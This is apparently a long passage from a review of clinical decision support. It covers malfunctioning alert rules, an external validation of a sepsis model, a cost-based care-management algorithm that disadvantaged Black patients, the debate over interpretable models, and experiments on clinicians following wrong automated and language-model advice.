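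Anyone who opened the lead rule would probably have questioned a condition about a toddler's smoking, but nobody had a reason to open that one rule out of 201. The amiodarone rule would have looked correct to a doctor who didn't know the current drug codes. The antiplatelet rule was correct, but the service that supplied its information was faulty, and the hospital's teams took several weeks to find the fault. Readable rules were most useful once somebody knew which rule had failed, as in the overnight correction of the amiodarone alert.

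Such failures are probably common. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of these, 27 reported at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds had at least one every year. The sample was small and not representative, and people who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to answer. But Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar causes across different organisations and record systems, including code changes, upgrades and the transfer of rules between computing environments.

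Some of the faults were mistakes in a rule's design, which a careful reader has a better chance of catching. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions involving the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was that a rule's list of routes included some by which the drug does not reach the rest of the body. Such a rule might treat a steroid skin cream as if it were a steroid tablet. A pharmacist could spot this by reading the list, without any patient data.

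For the other faults, hospitals need tests and monitoring. Brigham and Women's Hospital had no regression testing, in which software reruns every rule on a set of invented patients after each change, including the rules nobody meant to alter. Such testing would have exposed the lead fault on the day it occurred. It could have missed the amiodarone fault if the invented patient still had the drug's old code, because the alert still worked for patients with that code. A panel of experts later drew up advice on building, testing and maintaining alerts, reported in *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts* (Wright, Ash and colleagues, 2018).

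Monitoring can be as simple as counting alerts. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for unusual patterns in graphs and used statistical process control, which signals a problem when a count moves outside its normal range. This performed reasonably well on past data where they could apply it. A sudden stop like that of the lead alert is easy to detect, but a slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert is much harder. This monitoring works equally well for opaque models because it uses only their outputs.

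### A sepsis model that performed poorly at another hospital

Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, the record-system supplier, to warn of sepsis. This model is separate from the Epic Deterioration Index. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients from a hospital whose data the developer had not used. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays they studied. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents.

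At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUROC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold.

This model was a logistic regression, so a person could in principle have read its weights, but Epic had not published them. Even with the weights, a reader could not have predicted the AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, because it depends on which patients the hospital treats, how its staff record their findings and when they order tests. Wong and colleagues could measure it without the weights because they had the model's scores and knew which patients had developed sepsis.

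A doctor could have seen part of the problem from a list of the model's inputs. According to the health news site STAT, the model used orders for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so an alert based partly on their order may come too late to help. The doctor would still have needed patient data to find out how much difference this made.

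STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model. The new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures therefore apply to the older version. Local training may improve accuracy, but it means that hospitals with the same product may have different models, and each model needs its own test.

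Another Michigan team reported in 2024 that the older model's AUROC was 0.62 when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about chance when they also excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to suspect and treat the illness. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore seems to have come from the clinicians. An ordinary validation can miss this fault if it doesn't check what staff already knew when each score was produced.

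### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems and insurers use software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from nurses. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such commercial algorithm at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm used insurance records to predict the cost of each patient's care over the next year, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

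The algorithm did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

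If the software had printed a full trace for each patient, the trace might have correctly shown that two emergency visits and last year's expensive medicines raised the expected cost. No step would have mentioned race, and each would have been a reasonable way to predict cost. The mistake was choosing to predict cost at all. Somebody could have found it by reading a one-line description of the target and asking whether cost was a fair measure of need.

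Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue that the investigation would have been much easier if the researchers could have followed the algorithm's reasoning. This is partly plausible, because seeing a large weight on past spending might have led them to the right question. But the researchers still had to compare patients' scores with independent measures of their health, separately for each race, to show that the algorithm disadvantaged Black patients and by how much. When they worked with the manufacturer to change the algorithm to predict a combination of cost and health, the bias fell by 84%.

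The pneumonia models had a similar fault in their target. The researchers wanted to know who would be in danger without hospital care, but the records showed who had died after receiving the care their doctors chose. Doctors noticed the error because it was concentrated in one term that contradicted what they knew. In the care-management algorithm, the error was spread over many inputs, none of which looked strange.

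| Fault | Reading the rules or weights | Testing on past patients | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma appears protective | Finds it if the reader knows the medicine | Misses it, because the patients had been treated | Could find it, perhaps after harm |
| Alerts stop firing | Finds some faults if somebody opens the right rule | Finds it if test patients have current codes | Finds sudden stops easily and slow declines with difficulty |
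| Sepsis model is inaccurate | May reveal suspicious inputs | Finds it with another hospital's data | Finds it if staff record the outcomes |
| Cost replaces need | Misses it without a description of the target | Finds it if testers measure health by group | Finds it with the same measures |

### Should high-stakes models have to be interpretable?

Rudin disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she suggests that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. She does not accept post hoc explanations of a black box as a substitute for an interpretable model. An explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it. If the explanation sometimes disagrees, it is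 sometimes wrong, and the user may not know when.

The pneumonia case fits her proposal well. Caruana and colleagues could find the dangerous patterns in their additive model, and it also had the highest AUROC of the models they compared. It scored 0.857 on the patients they tested, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

The other three cases show that Rudin's proposal would leave many faults in place. The rules in Boston were interpretable, but some failed for years. An interpretable algorithm that predicted cost would have disadvantaged the same patients. Rudin could reply that the sepsis model did not meet her standard, since her definition of a black box includes models that a company keeps secret. Publishing the model's inputs would probably have helped, but the hospitals using it would still have had to test it on their own patients.

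### London's comparison with drugs

The philosopher and bioethicist Alex John London argues that medicine often has reliable treatments before it has reliable explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Their causal explanations may also be wrong, as with the idea that bacteria eat the glucose in spinal fluid. He therefore wants hospitals to judge models as they judge other treatments, preferably in randomized trials. He calls it a "lethal prejudice" to choose a less accurate model because people can understand it, without evidence that patients benefit in some way that makes up for the lost accuracy.

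The sepsis model supports his emphasis on testing. The care-management algorithm also supports it, because Obermeyer and colleagues needed outcome data to show the bias, but a trial that measured only costs would have missed it.

The pneumonia networks are a harder case for London. They had excellent results on past patients, and the project intended to run a clinical trial. Its researchers had to decide whether it was safe to try a system on patients when it might send people with asthma home. London could reply that accuracy on past records is not the evidence he asks for, and that a trial with careful safety monitoring might have caught the problem early. But drugs go through laboratory and animal studies before doctors test them on patients, and reading a model can similarly reveal dangers before a trial begins.

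Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, objects that drug trials and software trials don't support the same conclusions. Researchers often expect a drug's average effect to carry over to similar patients elsewhere, but a model may fail at another hospital in the same city because of distribution shift, a difference between the patients or data it was trained on and those it is later used on. Grote's example is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. In Thailand, poor lighting produced many images the system could not grade.

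The Boston alerts failed at the hospital that had built them, because other software had changed. Even a perfect trial in 2008 would not have protected against the new amiodarone code in 2009. A hospital that follows London's advice therefore has to keep testing, whether it uses readable rules or opaque models.

Yoon and colleagues make another reply to London, using a well-known experiment from outside medicine. Ribeiro and colleagues trained an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow behind the wolves. Developers could miss this in ordinary accuracy figures if the test photographs had the same backgrounds. Yoon and colleagues argue that examining a model's errors and reasons lets developers find such faults on a computer, faster and more cheaply than through repeated trials. They propose this as an addition to testing, not a replacement.

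### Do post hoc explanations give false assurance?

The wolf example relied on a post hoc explanation. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues warned against requiring such explanations. These methods often fit a simpler model that the user can understand, but the black box still makes the decision. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" because it makes people think they understand the black box when they don't.

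Babic and colleagues give three further reasons for caution. Changing a few pixels in an image may produce a very different explanation, even when a doctor can't see the change. After a mistake, a post hoc explanation may lead an investigator to look in the wrong place. And if regulators approved only models with good explanations, developers might have to give up more accurate ones, especially for images and genetic data. Babic and colleagues would rather regulators assessed how well a system works when its intended users use it, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices.

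Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heat map shows where a model found something but not what it found, so a doctor may assume that the model used the same feature a doctor would. They recommend establishing that a model is safe by validating it thoroughly on different groups of patients. They consider explanations useful for checking a model as a whole, but not for justifying a single decision.

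Grote describes a study by DeGrave and colleagues of models that seemed to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays. Many of the models relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A heat map can reveal a shortcut as obvious as a text marker, even if it is too crude for other purposes. A developer who finds a suspicious explanation can run further tests, but a doctor at the bedside usually has to act on it. For both, a reassuring explanation is weak evidence that the model is sound, since the method may have missed the problem.

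Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes. A doctor could have found the asthma fault this way, without examining the neural network's internal workings, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and seeing that asthma lowered the predicted risk. But someone would have had to think of testing asthma, or test all 46 inputs. Interactions would take much longer to check, because 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs and a harmful pattern may involve three or more inputs. If an alert depended on an outdated drug code, the method would reveal the fault only if the tester entered the current code.

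Babic and colleagues do not object to interpretable models, which they distinguish from black boxes with added explanations. They recommend interpretable models where fairness requires open procedures, such as for allocating a limited number of dialysis machines, even at some loss of accuracy. Places in a care-management programme are also scarce, so this recommendation seems to apply to the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. But a hospital could publish every weight in a cost model and still allocate the places unfairly. Openness would help only if it covered the choice of what the model predicts and allowed outsiders to check who benefited.

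### Can a less accurate system serve patients better?

The philosophers Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretability even when it makes a system somewhat less accurate. They argue that a more accurate prediction can improve a patient's health only if clinicians understand it, accept it and act on it. People sometimes reject good advice from an algorithm, especially after seeing it make a mistake or when they find it opaque. Patients may therefore do better with a slightly less accurate system that clinicians understand and use than with a more accurate black box that they ignore. On this view, always preferring accuracy can be as harmful as the prejudice London describes.

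Their argument is about possible benefits and rests mainly on research into people's preferences and behaviour. It would be stronger if a trial showed that patients did better because their clinicians used the more readable of two systems. London could accept such a trial as evidence of the compensating benefit he asks for. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears, and is about what hospitals should do before anyone has run the trial.

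The four faults are only indirectly relevant to this argument, which is more about how clinicians use advice than how developers find mistakes. In Boston, clinicians were the first to report the extra alerts. Staff who understand a system and pay attention to it may report its errors better, while those who routinely dismiss its alerts may not notice a change. However, clinicians' understanding of the system never prompted a report of the missing amiodarone and lead alerts.

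Yoon and colleagues also consider responsibility, using the example of a model that misclassifies Covid-19 as a cold, so that a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. A doctor who could see that the model's reasoning was faulty but followed it anyway is more to blame than one who couldn't have known. Interpretability therefore affects who is accountable, whatever its effect on accuracy. Holding doctors accountable in this way may be fair if they have the time and knowledge to check the reasoning. Otherwise, a readable model could shift blame from the developer to doctors who had little chance of finding the fault.

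Yoon and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an American lawsuit from 2018. A doctor had prescribed two weight-loss drugs that the software recommended, although they were unsuitable for the patient, and she died. A court initially ruled for the doctor and the software company because the medical expert who criticised the doctor did not know enough about programming. An appeal later succeeded. Yoon and colleagues observe that the secrecy of commercial software makes such investigations harder whether or not it uses AI. A trace could help protect future patients by showing investigators which rule produced the recommendation, but in this case the investigation came after the patient had died.

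### Simple models and hybrids

Grote shares some of Rudin's aims but doubts that simple models are the solution for much of medicine. He thinks opacity is a problem when it obscures whether a model will work on new patients, or when it keeps clinicians and models from working well together. Simplicity may help with both, but he thinks transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new settings. He cites research in which people overloaded with information struggled to spot errors even in quite simple models.

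The sepsis and alert cases support his doubts, because a regression and a set of explicit rules both failed when conditions changed. He also doubts that regression or decision trees could replace deep learning where it performs exceptionally well, as in some medical imaging tasks.

He prefers hybrids, which he calls "moderate" interpretability by design. One example, by Barnett and colleagues, is a neural network that predicts whether a lump on a mammogram is cancerous. It compares the lump's edges with typical examples learned using radiologists' markings, and shows the comparison to the doctor. During training, the researchers penalised the network for using irrelevant parts of the image, which makes it less likely to rely on a shortcut, as the Covid-19 models did with text markers.

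Radiologists had an AUROC of 0.91 on this task, and the network was about seven points lower. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared, and that researchers have yet to show that the design gives developers better control or reduces diagnostic errors. The approach also depends on doctors knowing what to look for, so it may be less useful for diseases they understand poorly. If accuracy and interpretability still conflict, Grote would choose a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs steadily across hospitals over one that does extremely well in some conditions and fails badly in others. He acknowledges that this choice depends partly on values. A hospital would need results from several sites to tell which model performs steadily.

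## How often do clinicians follow wrong automated advice?

When testing and monitoring both miss a fault, only the clinician who receives the recommendation can keep it from harming the patient. Researchers began measuring how well clinicians catch wrong advice long before hospitals used neural networks. In a typical experiment, they give clinicians invented or past cases, include advice they know is wrong with some of the cases, and count the clinicians' wrong answers.

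### Electrocardiograms, prescriptions and mammograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and for decades ECG machines have printed a computer's interpretation next to it. The older programs mostly apply criteria that experts wrote, such as limits on the height and spacing of the waves, but the doctor sees only the conclusion.

*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) describes an experiment with 105 residents, doctors in specialist training, at teaching conferences. They heard a short case and took a handout from a concealed stack. Every handout showed the same ECG, but some added a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The false reading made no significant difference to how the residents interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended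 revascularisation, a procedure to reopen or bypass blocked arteries, compared with 10% of the others. Among residents who themselves thought the ECG showed ischaemia, 54% of those who saw the false reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who did not. The false reading may have given them the confidence to act on a diagnosis they had already made. A study that asked only for a diagnosis would have missed this effect, but the experiment used a single ECG, so it cannot show how general the effect is.

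False readings also affect the treatment of real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examines 988 primary care patients in one Swedish region whom ECG software diagnosed with one of these two rhythm disturbances. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 patients, and doctors failed to correct it for 36 of them (40%). Twelve patients unnecessarily received anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. These counts depend on what the doctors wrote in the records. *Black Box Warning* cites another study in which clinicians accepted false readings of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs in 10%.

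In their prescribing experiment with 120 medical students, Lyell and colleagues also measured how often the students made mistakes with no alerts at all.

| Decision support | Scenarios where students prescribed the unsafe drug | Scenarios where students withheld the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Even without alerts, students prescribed the unsafe drug in about half of the scenarios, so the faulty software accounts for only 29 of the 78 percentage points of this error. False alerts explain most of the cases in which students withheld a safe drug. The two faults always occurred together, so some students may have assumed the false alert marked the only problem on the list and stopped looking. Students followed about 92% of the correct alerts and 64% of the false ones.

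These alerts were very easy to understand. Each one stated the supposed problem with the drug, and the students could check it in the drug reference. Automation bias can therefore occur even when the advice isn't opaque.

Early mammography software caused omission errors. It marked suspicious spots on the image, and radiologists were supposed to examine the rest as carefully as before. In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues in Britain tested readers on cancers that the software had failed to mark. Readers who used the software recognised 21% of these cancers, while a separate group who saw the same films without it recognised 46%. The absence of a mark seems to have reassured the first group.

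*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies from health care and other fields. Most found that decision support improved performance overall, but researchers often overlooked the new errors it could introduce. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises the review's medical results, in which clinicians gave up a correct answer in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing wrong advice. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes a wrong judgment 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so a clinician who would be wrong in 40% of cases without advice would be wrong in about 50% with wrong advice.

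### Attention

Parasuraman and Manzey give the most influential psychological account of these errors in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency here means that people monitor a machine less closely because other tasks compete for their attention. Researchers had usually studied it separately from automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

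Their account could explain why people in some of the studies that Lyell and colleagues cite followed wrong advice even after opening all the information they needed. These people may have looked at the information without taking it in, just as a radiologist can look directly at a tumour in an unmarked part of an image and not recognise it.

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias affects both experts and novices, in teams and individually, and neither training nor instructions can prevent it. These are strong claims, and much of the evidence for them comes from aviation and industrial control rooms, where people supervise a machine for hours, whereas a doctor usually consults decision support about one patient at a time.

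If competing demands on attention cause automation bias, a heavier workload should make it worse. Lyell and colleagues increased the workload in two ways. Some scenarios had 17 relevant pieces of information instead of six, and in others a pop-up task interrupted the students, who had to find and remember three facts to calculate a dose. Neither change had a significant effect on omission or commission errors. One interruption per patient may be too mild a test, since a junior doctor on a ward may be interrupted several times while writing one prescription. But the result counts somewhat against explanations that rely on workload alone.

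Following wrong advice can also be reasonable, because the system is usually right. Suppose a doctor answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a program answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 30% of the questions, and the program will be right in three-quarters of those disagreements. A doctor who always defers to the program will raise their accuracy from 75% to 90% but will also follow all of its mistakes. An observer who looked only at those mistakes would see complete over-reliance. The behaviour is a bias only if the doctor had information that pointed to the mistake, or could easily have obtained it, and gave it too little weight. The students with the drug reference clearly had easy access to such information, but in many of the later experiments it is harder to tell whether the participants did.

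### Experiments with artificial intelligence

In 2021 Gaube and colleagues tested whether physicians respond differently to advice when they are told it comes from a computer. They showed chest X-rays with written advice to 265 physicians, about half radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as the output of an AI system. Radiologists made more mistakes when the advice was wrong, whatever the label, even though they rated advice labelled as AI lower. The other physicians also made more mistakes when the advice was wrong, but the label did not lower their ratings.

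Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the findings are. A purported AI system suggested a rating for each. It was right about the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong about 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
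| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestions were incorrect. But the radiologists never classified these mammograms without a suggestion, so the table can't show how many of the errors they would have made anyway.

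*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group apparently had only three readers, so one unusually careful or credulous person could account for much of the difference.

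Pathologists often have to estimate amounts, such as the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathologists to do this for 20 images, first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In each round, the pathologists had limited time for half of the images. The AI made them more accurate on average, but in about 7% of the assessments, a pathologist replaced a correct earlier estimate with a wrong one after seeing a wrong suggestion.

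Some of these reversals might have happened without the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice rarely give exactly the same number. The rate also depends on the researchers' choice of how close an estimate had to be to count as right.

A measure called the weight of advice avoids this decision:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete adoption). If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, although about 0.5 is generally reasonable for good advice that is independent of their own estimate. In an earlier study, general practitioners estimating cancer risks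 with AI gave its advice a weight of 0.54. In a related statistical model of the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the pathologist's own. Moving about halfway towards the AI's estimate is sensible on average, but clinicians who always do so will be partly misled when it is wrong.

The time limit did not make reversals more frequent, but it made the pathologists give the AI more weight and made their wrong estimates worse. This supports the attention explanation better than the prescribing experiment does.

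### Language models

A language model's advice is often longer and more persuasive than a number or a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the preprint of a randomized trial in Pakistan that was later published in NEJM AI. The 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

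Consulting the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on a scale that covered their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. Those given flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

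Only three of the six cases had errors, so if the groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with errors was probably about twice the overall difference. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so some of the difference reflects the loss of useful help. The trial therefore can't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. It also can't show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it.

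Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied mistakes that a system made on its own. They built CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and uses a language model to write an answer with citations. Each of 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

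The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. They adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues do not call this automation bias, because they reserve the term for near-total deference. Under the broader definition used for most of the other experiments, giving up about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong counts as substantial automation bias.

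Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that no source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. This does not prove that the citations persuaded them, because nobody assigned good and bad citations at random, and a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to read a vague passage as support for it. Still, the result shows that checking a source does not reliably protect against a wrong answer when the source appears to support it.

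*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study of 68 participants, 59 of them nurses. Each participant accepted or rejected 21 recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. After every decision, they learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the right ones (112 of 680).

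A participant who remembered the feedback would have known well before the end that the system was often wrong. Average trust fell only slightly over the session, and in only one of the two sets of cases. Participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale, but often accepted the wrong ones anyway. Choudhury and colleagues recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not verify their credentials. They also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rate may be somewhat higher.

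Some clinicians rely little on automated advice, as dermatologists did in an online experiment by Küper and colleagues. Dermatologists judge skin lesions every day and may reasonably have trusted their own judgment more than an unfamiliar program, while many of the nurses were deciding about diagnoses they would not normally make. Clinicians who ignore advice will rarely follow a mistake, but they will also miss the corrections that made CORA useful.

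### One experiment, several rates

Much of the gap between the 7% in the pathology study and the 80% error rate among Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists comes from what the researchers counted. The 28 pathologists made 560 assessments, and in about 38 they changed a correct estimate to a wrong one. The 560 include every assessment where the AI was right, and every one where the pathologist was wrong from the start and had no correct estimate to give up. Dratsch and colleagues' figure covers only mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, and it includes errors the radiologists might have made without the AI.

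The data from Chanda and colleagues can illustrate this, because their totals are detailed enough to calculate several rates for the same physicians.

| What to count | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost after wrong advice, out of all decisions | 17 of 736 | 2% |
| Right answers lost, out of cases where the physician was right and the advice wrong | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Wrong final answers, out of all cases with wrong advice | 61 of 92 | 66% |
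| Increase in wrong answers after wrong advice | From 44 to 61 of 92 | 18 percentage points |

All four rates are correct. The pathologists' 7% can be compared with the 2% in the top row, and Dratsch's 80% with the 66%. CORA's answer was right in the other six of the 23 reversals from right to wrong, so those six weren't cases of following wrong advice.

The rate in the top row also depends on how often the system is wrong. If CORA had made twice as many mistakes and the physicians had reacted to each in the same way, the rate would have doubled to about 5%. A hospital might want this number because it estimates how often the system's advice will change a right decision to a wrong one. The 35% figure is more useful for comparing how easily different clinicians give up a right answer.

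The increase of 18 percentage points is the best estimate of the damage from wrong advice, because it subtracts the mistakes people make on their own. Measuring it requires unaided answers to the same cases, from the same clinicians or a comparison group. Lyell and colleagues collected such answers, as did Jabbour and colleagues in an experiment that also tested explanations.

Another method is to count every answer that agrees with a wrong suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging with residents, classifies all such answers as automation bias. This count includes residents who would have chosen the same wrong category without the suggestion, and it leaves out any resident whom the suggestion pushed from the right category to a wrong one other than the one suggested.

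Experiments that ask for an initial answer before showing the advice may underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, and CORA's users recorded theirs minutes before they saw the advice. In many hospitals, the risk score or alert is on the screen from the beginning, and clinicians who never form an independent opinion have nothing to compare it with.

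### Experience and difficulty

More experienced clinicians usually follow wrong advice less often. Both imaging experiments found this, and the pathologists with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates also relied less on AI. But the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still classified more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

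Knowledge of the particular task may matter more than years of practice in recognising wrong advice. A cardiologist with 20 years' experience will recognise a false ECG reading more easily than a surgeon with 30. Hospitals often introduce decision support to help staff with tasks outside their specialty, so the clinicians it helps most may also be the least able to notice its errors.

Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while those who were confident during the assisted round relied on it more. A plausible explanation for the second finding is that agreeing with the AI made them more confident. If so, asking clinicians after they have seen the advice how confident they are would be a poor way to detect over-reliance.

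Researchers also disagree about whether people rely more on advice when a case is difficult. Choudhury and colleagues found that participants trusted recommendations less on cases they considered difficult. But they measured trust with a rating, and people who distrust a recommendation may still accept it if they have no better idea. Counting reversals can also hide the effect of difficulty. Few clinicians start with the right answer on a very hard case, so few can switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and the rate of reversals may fall even if everyone is copying the program.

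### Planted errors and real patients

In most of these experiments, the automated advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The suggested category was wrong for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch's main set. In the prescribing experiment, half of the scenarios with software had faulty alerts. In Pakistan, the physicians assigned to flawed advice received it in half of their cases. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions, and the Swedish ECG software was wrong in 9% of its diagnoses of the two rhythm disturbances.

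Planting frequent errors in a study could bias its results in either direction. Participants who notice several errors may become more careful, so the study may underestimate how often clinicians follow a rare error on the ward after months of good advice. It may overestimate this if researchers choose or invent errors that are more plausible than typical software faults. Doctors would not follow an obviously wrong reminder, such as one to order a mammogram for a baby boy.

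The mix of patients is also artificial. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied how this affects radiologists, using mammograms from women, half of whom had cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists find cancer in about five or six of every 1,000 women. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the images may look harder at unmarked areas but also be more willing to believe a false mark.

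Nobody was at risk in the experiments with written cases and stored images, which could make participants careless, although Lyell and colleagues asked their students to treat each case as a real patient. Participants also couldn't repeat a test, ask a colleague or see how the patient was the next morning, as doctors often can when they have doubts. Any of these might expose wrong advice before it causes harm. But a busy ward may leave less time for checking than a quiet online session.

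Studies of actual care are much rarer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that they usually measured short-term task performance, not patient outcomes. Four of the 26 studies about treatment decisions defined success by clinical outcomes. About 86% of the 140 studies reported benefits, but they measured very different outcomes, so this figure is not an estimate of how often AI helps.

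The Swedish ECG study shows that doctors follow wrong advice with real patients and some patients receive unnecessary drugs as a result. The best contrary evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes in detail. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. If radiologists had overlooked cancers because the AI had not flagged them, more women in the AI group should have developed symptoms or received a diagnosis before their next screening. These interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other. The confidence interval makes an increase of more than about 18% unlikely. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false marks did not lead to more false alarms overall.

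MASAI shows that patients can have good results even if clinicians are much less accurate on selected AI errors, as long as those errors are rare enough. It does not show that radiologists rejected the AI's mistakes because, as with CORA, the cancers they found thanks to the AI may have outnumbered those they missed because of it. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems fair for the percentages but not for the existence of the bias, which has appeared in tasks as different as prescribing and reading brain scans.

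### Do clinicians trust readable rules less blindly?

None of these experiments compares how clinicians respond to rule-based and learned advice of equal accuracy. To test this, researchers could write one set of recommendations, some of them wrong, and randomly present each as the result of a short protocol with its trace or as the output of a learned model without one. A third group would answer without help. The researchers could then see whether the trace helped clinicians reject wrong advice, and whether it also made them reject correct advice more often.

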